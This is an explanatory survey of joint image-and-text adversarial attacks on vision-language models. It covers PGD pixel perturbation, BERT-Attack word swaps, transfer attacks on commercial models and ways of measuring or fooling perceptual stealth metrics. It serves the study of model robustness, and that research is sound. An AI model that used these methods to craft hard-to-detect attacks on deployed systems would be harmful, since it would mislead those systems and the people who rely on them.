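# Dividing the perturbation budget between image and text in joint adversarial attacks

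## What a joint image and text attack is allowed to change

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that produces one output from an image and a text. For example, it can answer a question about a photograph or score how well a caption matches a photograph. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. An adversarial attack makes small, calculated changes to an input so that the model fails on something it would otherwise have got right. A joint attack changes both the image and the text of the same input, whereas an image-only attack leaves the text alone.

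Researchers studying these attacks set a perturbation budget in advance, which is the largest change the attack may make to an input. An attack on a single modality needs only one budget, but for a joint attack they must choose both an image budget and a text budget.

### How the model combines its inputs

A vision-language model first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, divided the models of that period into aligned and fused models. An aligned model such as CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and compares their embeddings. A fused model also has a multimodal encoder, which combines the two embeddings into one. Zhang and colleagues used two fused models, ALBEF and TCL, each with a 12-layer image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and a 6-layer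 multimodal encoder.

A model's design affects which tasks it can do. In the tests, CLIP handled only image-text retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption). ALBEF also handled visual entailment (deciding whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither) and visual grounding (finding the region of an image that a phrase describes).

The attacker's goal also depends on the model. Against CLIP, the attacker tries to push the image and text embeddings apart, and moving either one helps. Against ALBEF, the attacker tries to push the mixed embedding away from its original position, so the effect of a pixel change can depend on the text paired with the image.

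Attacks on encoders remain relevant to more recent systems, which join a vision encoder to a large language model. As *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out, an attacker can craft an altered image on an open-source model and then use it against any system with the same vision encoder.

### Changing pixels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a label they chose. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

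The direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains simply why this works. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A bigger image has a bigger $n$, so the same $\varepsilon$ moves the total further. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 colour values, so a shift of 2/255 in each one moves the total by about $1{,}180m$. Real networks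 are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

The usual image budget caps the largest change to any single colour value, which is a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions such as 2/255 or 8/255. The cap doesn't limit how many values may change, and attacks generally change nearly all of them.

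The standard way to spend an image budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct one, and it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the cap.
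2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every colour value the direction that would raise the loss.
3. Move every colour value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has gone past the cap back to the cap, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

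Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were similar. This is decent evidence that PGD achieves most of the increase in loss that a gradient-based attack can under a given cap, though the tests used small classifiers of digits and thumbnail photographs. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

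The cap may not match what people can see. Mądry and colleagues chose it as a proxy for perceptual similarity and left fuller measures of similarity to later research.

### Changing words

An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts. No word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker has to replace whole words and test the effect.

Many joint attacks borrow their method from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which uses BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words in sentences. The attack first hides each word of the text in turn and measures how far the target model's score for the correct label drops. It then starts with the words that cause big drops, because the model relies on them.

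To find substitutes, the attack gives BERT the full sentence with nothing hidden and takes its top predictions at the chosen position. Leaving the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. In an example from Li and colleagues, if the last word of "I like the cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well. The attack tries the candidates one by one and stops if one makes the target model fail. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowered the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word on the list.

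In one example from a test of whether a model can detect contradictions between sentences, BERT-Attack replaced "Some rooms have balconies" with "Many rooms have balconies", which changed the model's output from contradiction to neutral. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT-Attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by replacing 4.4% of the words, about nine or ten words per review.

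BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary for sentiment tasks. They also expected the method's replacements to be less reasonable in very short texts, which provide little context. This is a problem for joint attacks because the texts in vision-language tasks are usually very short.

Newer attacks still swap words but search for the replacements differently. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the ranking of words by importance, because an unimportant word may have a very damaging replacement. They try candidates at every position and keep the sentence that is the worst match for the whole image and five crops of it.

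### What counts as success, and what the attacker knows

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. Each study defines failure for itself, and the definitions differ enough to affect the rate.

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, started with 5,000 inputs per dataset that the model got right before the attack, so every failure they counted appeared only afterward. For tasks where the model draws a box around an object, they counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

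In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked large commercial models to answer yes or no whether a picture matched a caption. Their joint attack had a success rate of 78.61% on GPT-5. But GPT-5 scored 23.88% on the same measure with no attack, so the attack accounts for about 55 percentage points. The 78.61% can't be compared directly with figures from Yin and colleagues, which measure something different.

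Most of these attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the model gives any wrong output. A targeted attack has to make the model give one particular output, which is harder.

Success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case.

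*HQA-VLAttack* (2026) divides black-box attacks on vision-language models into those that query the target many times and those that use transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the altered input using a model they have access to, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the target. In the strictest version, as in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), the attacker may not contact the target while preparing the input.

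Li, Xu and colleagues ran plain PGD on images with ALBEF as the surrogate and measured how often each model then failed to rank a correct caption first. The attack succeeded 93.74% of the time on ALBEF itself, 24.03% on TCL, which is also a fused model, and 10.67% on a version of CLIP. So a budget that is ample in the white-box setting may achieve very little against a model the attacker has never had access to.

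### Two budgets in two units

With these pieces in place, the general problem fits on one line. Let $I$ and $T$ be the original image and text, $I'$ and $T'$ the altered ones, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the loss. The attacker wants

$$\max_{I',\,T'} L(I', T', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I' - I\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_I \quad \text{and} \quad d(T, T') \le \varepsilon_T$$

where $\varepsilon_I$ is the image budget, $\varepsilon_T$ the text budget and $d$ some measure of how far the text has changed. Papers vary the objective. Yin and colleagues ask for a wrong prediction, while Li, Xu and colleagues minimise the similarity between the image and text embeddings. The pair of constraints stays.

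There are two common choices for $d$. One is the number of replaced words. Zhang and colleagues allowed one, and so did Li, Xu and colleagues four years later. Shen and colleagues state the limit in general form, as a maximum number of substitutions. The other choice is to require a minimum sentence similarity. A separate network, the sentence encoder, turns the original and the altered text into embeddings, and the attack discards any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original is too low. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) Yin and colleagues applied both limits, allowing at most one changed word and requiring a similarity of at least 0.95.

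A change can pass both limits and still be easy to spot. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the candidate with the highest similarity to the original question was "What material is the table make of?" That is the smallest possible change by the count, and the sentence encoder rated it as nearly identical, but most readers of English would notice the wrong verb form.

Zhang and colleagues capped pixel changes at 2/255, so each colour value could move by at most 0.8% of its range. They also let the attack replace one word, which is a large share of a short text. Yin and colleagues found that texts average 6.21 words in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, and 3.57 words in RefCOCO, a set of phrases that identify objects in pictures. Replacing one word therefore changes about 16% of a typical question and 28% of a typical phrase. Even 16% is nearly four times the share of words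 that BERT-Attack replaced in film reviews.

An attack has far more options for changing the image than the text. With ten candidate replacements per word, a common setting, a six-word question has about sixty one-word variants, and a computer can try them all. Under a cap of 2/255, each colour value in an 8-bit image can take up to five values: the original, and one or two steps up or down. For an image 224 pixels on a side, the number of allowed variants has more than 105,000 digits.

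A one-word text budget also can't be reduced without ruling out text changes altogether, whereas an attacker who finds an image budget of 2/255 too visible can drop to 1/255. This may be why published image budgets vary a good deal while the text budget has mostly stayed at one word. Yin and colleagues used 16/255 for most tasks, eight times the cap of Zhang and colleagues, and 4/255 where the model had to locate an object. Li, Xu and colleagues used 8/255. All of them allowed only one word to change.

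The formula limits image changes in pixel steps and text changes in words, with no conversion between the two units. Whoever runs the attack sets both limits. This leaves open how the change should be divided between the image and the text, and who would notice it.

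## How stealth is measured in images

An altered image is stealthy if whoever checks it can't tell that someone has changed it. Stealth depends on the observer, since a person who has just seen the original photograph will notice more than a moderator who sees only the altered one.

Most research on attacks reports a pixel norm rather than using human observers. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

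### What a pixel norm counts

A pixel norm reduces the differences between two images to one number. If the original $x$ and the altered image $x'$ each have $n$ colour values, the $p$-norm of the change is

$$\|x' - x\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x'_i - x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The value of $p$ sets how much large changes count relative to small ones. With $p = 1$ the norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest changes count for more, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, used for most image budgets, measures only the largest one. Researchers also use a "0-norm", which counts how many values changed.

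Which of two changes is bigger can depend on which of these norms is used. An image 299 pixels on a side has 268,203 colour values. Moving all of them by one step out of 255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and a 2-norm of about 518. Moving just one value by 128 steps gives 128 under both norms. The single-value change is therefore 128 times as large by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but only about a quarter as large by the 2-norm. Both changes are hard to see. Many of Sen and colleagues' participants never found a single altered red value, even when it had moved by 128 steps.

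No pixel norm depends on where in the image the changes are. Shuffling the differences to new positions would leave every norm the same, but could make them much more or less visible. Noise stands out on a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour, and is hard to see in grass or fur, where they already vary. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, saw this with their attack, which left more visible traces in images with flat regions than in heavily textured ones.

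### Testing pixel norms on people

Sen and colleagues tested pixel norms using the just noticeable difference, a concept from experimental psychology. If a norm matched human perception, all barely noticeable changes to a photograph would be the same distance from the original under that norm.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change to it step by step. They submitted the image when they first noticed a difference. The changes were either adversarial noise or artificial patterns, such as scattered dots or a rectangle.

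The usual norms were very poor predictors of when people notice a change. In the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 steps, but a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at only 12, so these two just-noticeable changes differ greatly in $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the macaw image, PGD noise became noticeable at a 2-norm of about 1,049, whereas an even shift of every value towards mid-grey became noticeable at about 4,402. The root-mean-square change per colour value was about 2 steps for the noise and 8.5 for the shift.

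One comparison rules out every $p$-norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. Two patterns each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, one at random positions and the other around the eyes. At equal strength, the two patterns have the same $p$-norm for every $p$, but participants noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 steps and the scattered change at a median of 62.

A norm can still be a rough guide. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm came closest, though it also varied considerably. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original whenever they liked, which few real observers can do.

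### SSIM and LPIPS

Many researchers now report one or both of two perceptual metrics alongside the norm. The older one is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers designed to measure how much compression degrades a picture. It takes two images and compares them through a small window that moves across both. In each window it computes

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xx'} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'} + C_3}$$

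where $\mu$ is the mean of the values in the window, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two images. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and the constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the score falls as they become less alike.

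The same perturbation lowers SSIM more in a smooth region, such as sky, than in a textured one, such as grass, while its norm is the same in both. Suppose an attack randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 8 steps, the most that a cap of 8/255 allows. With the usual constants, SSIM drops to about 0.49 in a patch of sky where the values have a standard deviation of 1, but only to about 0.98 in a patch of grass where the standard deviation is 40.

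The newer metric is learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS. It compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, computed it mainly with AlexNet, as follows:

1. Run each image through the network and record the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, at five successive layers.
2. Rescale the activations at each position to a standard length, then adjust for the size of the layer so that big layers don't dominate.
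3. Join all the results for an image into one long list, $\phi(x)$.
4. Take the straight-line distance between the two lists:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Identical images have an LPIPS distance of 0, and larger values mean the images look less alike. The original version of LPIPS weights the activations to fit a set of human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because the metric's inventors had found that it works well without them.

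Both metrics need the original image as well as the altered one. An attacker has the original and can check a perturbation against either metric, but a website that receives an upload usually can't.

### How closely the metrics track human scores

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, compared 15 fidelity metrics and three pixel norms with human ratings. They altered 12 photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Under controlled laboratory lighting, 18 viewers saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

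The $\ell_\infty$ norm had the lowest correlation with the viewers' average scores, at 0.517. SSIM reached 0.936, and the Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) metric had the highest correlation, at 0.977. Fezza and colleagues concluded that fidelity metrics should replace pixel norms.

Their figures are strong evidence against the $\ell_\infty$ norm but weak evidence against the 2-norm. The 2-norm had a correlation of 0.914, higher than those of seven of the fifteen metrics, and only MAD was better at putting the images in the right order. The second-best metric overall, peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the 2-norm on a logarithmic scale when all the images are the same size, and the two had the same rank correlation, 0.958.

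The strengths in this experiment ranged from invisible to very annoying, so a metric can score well by separating obvious damage from faint damage. Stealth depends on small differences near the point where people begin to notice, and Sen and colleagues found that SSIM failed there too. On the panda photograph, adversarial noise and a uniform shift were both barely noticeable but had clearly different SSIM scores.

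Sen and colleagues also tried a distance based on the last hidden layer of a network, and it did worse than the 3-norm. In the macaw image, scattered red dots became noticeable at a distance of 1.8 and PGD noise at 13.6. This was a hard test for the measure because they had computed the noise to disrupt the same network.

LPIPS did better in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, which covered seven types of attack at three strengths each. An attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers judged its images different from the originals. Even an untrained network matched viewers' judgements better than the 2-norm did. But these are averages over many images, so the 0.94 doesn't show how reliable LPIPS is for any single image.

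### How often people notice

A more direct way to measure stealth is to count how often people spot the alteration. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an altered image in random order, for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen. Participants said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements, including some on identical pairs.

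Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested whether people could spot altered images without the originals to compare them with. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, changes only the image and makes a model describe it as if it showed something else. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups.

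| Study | What viewers saw | Cap | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image in turn | 2/255 | 7% | 4.1% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image in turn | 4/255 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image in turn | 8/255 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | One image at a time | 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
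| Zhao and colleagues | One image at a time | 16/255 | 42% | 2.0% |

The last column matters because some people report a difference even when two images are identical. At 2/255, viewers called altered pairs different only about 3 percentage points more often than identical pairs. Going from 2/255 to 4/255 added 4 points to that gap, and going from 4/255 to 8/255 added 28.

Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study made more false alarms at the smaller cap, perhaps because faint noise left them less sure what to look for. Counting misses as well as false alarms, they labelled 70% of images correctly at 16/255 and about 60% at 8/255, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

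Those rates would be of little use to a moderator who rarely sees an altered image. If one upload in a hundred carried a perturbation of 8/255 and the moderator flagged images at the rates in the table, they would flag about 27 altered images and 683 clean ones out of 10,000 uploads. A moderator who expected few attacks would probably flag fewer images of both kinds.

Viewing conditions greatly affect the results. Half of Sen and colleagues' participants had noticed PGD noise on the macaw by the time it averaged about 2 steps per colour value, while Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers hardly noticed changes capped at 2 steps. Sen and colleagues' participants could take as long as they liked and watch the noise grow, and there was always a change to find. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second and used a blank screen, which makes small changes harder to catch. Their attacks also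 targeted classifiers trained to resist them, which may produce noise that looks different from noise made against ordinary models.

A second study by Zhao and colleagues shows how much visibility can vary under the same cap. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a cap of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 were actually perturbed, so the average selection rate was fixed at 50% and the results can only rank the attacks. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from its predecessor, M-Attack.

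The amount of noise explains only part of this ranking. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 changed pixels less on average than the other two attacks, which fits their lower rates. But SSA-CWA changed pixels slightly more than AnyAttack (0.059 against 0.054, on a scale from 0 to 1), and participants picked SSA-CWA's images far less often. The pattern of the noise must explain much of that difference.

### When a cap makes the change more visible

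Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found a case where capping pixel changes made an attack easier to see. Their attack, VIP, is meant to protect privacy. It alters an image so that a vision-language model overlooks an object in a chosen region while still describing the rest. They normally run it with no cap, and they compared this with caps of 0.2 (51/255) and 20/255 on two models.

| Model | Cap | Object still detected | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
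|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| Instruct-BLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 51/255 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| Instruct-BLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |

The altered images were further from the originals on both metrics with the cap of 51/255 than with no cap. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to texture. A change that is acceptable in a busy region can be conspicuous in a flat one, so a single cap for the whole image suits neither. They argue that a loose cap can be worse than none.

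Texture may not be the whole explanation, because nothing in the attack's objective steers noise towards busy regions. The cap may also prevent large changes in the few places where they would work best, forcing the attack to spread noise more widely and run for longer before it succeeds.

The result also doesn't extend to tight caps. At 20/255 the images scored best on both SSIM and LPIPS, but the models still detected the object three to five times as often as with no cap. The study had no human viewers, so these two metrics are its only evidence about visibility.

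### Attacking the metrics

An attacker can also target the metric. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets containing a reference image patch and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 sets where all the raters had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They added faint noise to that version until the metric ranked the other one as closer. The noise could change each colour value by up to just under 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a separate test, they changed only one pixel.

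| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Ranking flipped by faint noise | Ranking flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The last two columns cover only the sets where the metric initially agreed with people. LPIPS matched human choices best but was also the easiest to fool. DISTS, another metric based on a neural network, was nearly as accurate and resisted faint noise about as well as the 2-norm, so accurate metrics aren't always fragile. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the noise was imperceptible but didn't test this on other viewers.

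These attacks made the metric score an invisible change as large. An attacker who has to stay under a perceptual cap needs the reverse, a damaging change that the metric scores as small. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search for such changes within a limit on LPIPS. At the same limit of 0.5, viewers said the images differed in 9% of the pairs from one attack and 27% of the pairs from the other. One attack may have produced changes closer to the limit, but an LPIPS cap, like a pixel cap, doesn't guarantee a fixed level of visibility.

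The choice of measure also affects how often an attack succeeds at a given level of visibility. Viewers noticed 7% of the images from the subtler LPIPS attack at its lowest setting, and the same share from a pixel attack that could change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The LPIPS attack succeeded 47.9% of the time and the pixel attack 30.4%, each against a classifier trained to resist it.

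## How stealth is measured in text

Pixel noise can be too faint to see, but anyone who compares an altered text with the original can find the replaced word. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable. Researchers therefore look for altered texts that are valid, meaning people still give them the same correct label or answer as the original, and natural, meaning people think a person wrote them.

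Whether a word swap is valid depends on the task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives an example in which an attack replaces "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item, a change it describes as subtle. The swap is harmless when a model sorts news by topic, but it would matter a great deal in fact-checking.

Asking people is slow and expensive, so most studies rely on automatic measures.

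### Counting changed words

The simplest measure is the share of words the attack replaced. It identifies attacks that rewrite much of a text, but it weights all words equally.

Morris and colleagues give an example from TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) that swaps words for near-synonyms. In a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just". This changed only one of the review's eight words, but it turned a criticism into faint praise.

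### Sentence similarity

Most attacks check meaning with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE, whose embeddings are lists of 512 numbers, as *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) explains. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ of the original and the altered text, the similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

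*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), the paper that introduced the encoder, converts the cosine into an angle and scores similarity as $1 - \arccos(\cos(u,v))/\pi$. The two scales give different numbers for the same pair of texts. TextFooler's official minimum similarity is 0.841 on the angular scale, which is 0.878 as a plain cosine, according to Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

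The USE score carries some information about meaning. Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge 400 word replacements in context, and the share that people accepted rose with the score. But *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which studied texts that attackers plant in training data, found no strong correlation between USE scores and human ratings of film-review sentences.

USE is particularly bad at telling synonyms from antonyms. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) measured a similarity of 0.90 between "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad". Replacing "good" with "tasty" gave 0.89. Any similarity threshold low enough to allow "tasty" also allows "bad". Herel and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's training, which relies heavily on predicting text from its surroundings. Words with opposite meanings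 often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings are similar.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how word replacements affect similarity scores. They took the original versions of news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten words in each, using one type of replacement at a time. Average similarity fell at about the same rate for true synonyms, synonyms of another sense of the word, and antonyms. It stayed above roughly 0.80 even with random common words. Other forms of the same word, such as a verb in the wrong tense, scored highest.

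Suppose an attack changes "bat" to "club" in the caption "A man swings a bat in the park". A thesaurus may list the two words as synonyms. Only one word has changed, the grammar is correct, and Chiang and Lee's results suggest that the similarity would be about as high as for a true synonym. But a matching picture should now show golf instead of baseball. If a retrieval model returns a photograph of a golfer, that result is correct for the new caption, but the attack would count it as a success.

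A similarity floor is also much stricter for short texts. When Li and colleagues tested their BERT-Attack method, film reviews averaging 215 words kept a similarity of 0.86 after nine or ten replacements. In one set of sentences averaging eight words, replacing about one word per sentence lowered similarity to 0.40. Li and colleagues expected poorer replacements in very short texts, which may explain some of the drop.

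Requiring a high minimum similarity for a six-word question probably rules out most replacement words, and the rest are likely to be wrong forms of the original word. This would explain why "What material is the table make of?" had the highest similarity in Yin and colleagues' example.

### Grammar checkers and perplexity

Grammar checkers can catch some of these wrong forms. Most studies use LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Morris and colleagues ran it on texts from TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another synonym attack. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares".

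LanguageTool also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. The program then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. No grammar checker would flag the example of the man with the club.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

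$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to an even choice among 50 words at every position. *SemAttack* (2022), for example, used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to compute perplexity as a sign of language quality.

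Perplexity detects grammatical but awkward wording. But it also penalises rare words used correctly, and a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can easily score well. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model's top predictions, so they will tend to get low perplexity from another language model even when they change the meaning.

Perplexity values are hard to compare across texts. Suppose a swap makes one word 100 times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Perplexity more than doubles in a six-word question, because $100^{1/6} \approx 2.15$, but rises by only about 2% in a 215-word review. Some sentences also have such extreme values that *Double Perturbation* (2021) reported medians instead of averages. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, perplexity varied so much between attacks and datasets that it was hard to interpret.

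### What 378 readers noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report the most thorough human evaluation of these attacks. They ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers that label film and service reviews as positive or negative. From the successful attacks, they selected over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words, with the share of changed words varying up to 40%.

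The 378 participants were adults with at least a working knowledge of English, and 136 of them were native or bilingual speakers. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they suspected.
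2. They read four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and picked that number of words.
3. They saw the same four texts beside the originals and said whether the changes had added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

| Texts | Correct sentiment label | Called computer-altered | Changed words found, number not given | Clarity (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | n/a | 3.44 |
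| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 45.28% | 2.60 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 2.40 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 2.72 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 2.64 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 3.06 |

Participants gave the wrong label to 28% of altered texts, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. Results varied widely between attacks. People labelled texts from BAE, which also takes its replacements from BERT, correctly only slightly more often than chance. TextFooler's texts were nearly as valid as the originals, but people called most of them computer-altered.

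Clarity had a strong link with suspicion. Participants called 86.8% of the least clear altered texts computer-altered, against 25.5% of the clearest.

LanguageTool found grammar errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while human participants reported them in 38.9% of the altered texts they read without the original. When participants saw an altered text beside its original, they said the attack had added errors in 40.6% of cases.

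Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing a larger share of the words made people more suspicious of a text and made its meaning less clear, but they found no correlation between that share and validity. Changing fewer words may therefore make adversarial texts look more natural without making them more valid.

### How good are BERT-Attack's replacements?

BERT-Attack matters most here because so many joint attacks use its method. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants suspected 63.9% of the texts it altered, but found only 30.3% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, the lowest share among the nine attacks. Even when they knew how many words had been changed, they found only 44.3%.

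Participants' grammar judgements depended on whether they could see the original text. When they read BERT-Attack's texts alone, they reported errors in 23.7% of them, the lowest rate of the nine attacks. When they could also see the original, they said the attack had added errors in 55.4%, the highest rate. The two figures come from different texts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many replacements look wrong only next to the words they replaced.

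These results probably overstate how suspicious a one-word change would look. More than half of the BERT-Attack texts that participants read alone had over 30% of their words replaced. In Li and colleagues' own tests on BERT classifiers, the attack replaced an average of about 1% to 15% of the words, depending on the dataset.

Li and colleagues had reported much better results from a small check with three annotators. On film reviews, the annotators' accuracy fell only from 91% on the originals to 85% on altered texts. Ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.9 out of 5 for meaning and from 3.9 to 3.7 for grammar.

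Accuracy fell much further, from 90% to 70%, when people judged how two sentences relate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many words the two sentences share, because changing one of those words makes the relation harder to judge. Matching a caption to a picture also involves comparing two things, so the sentence-pair result may be a better guide to joint attacks than the film-review result.

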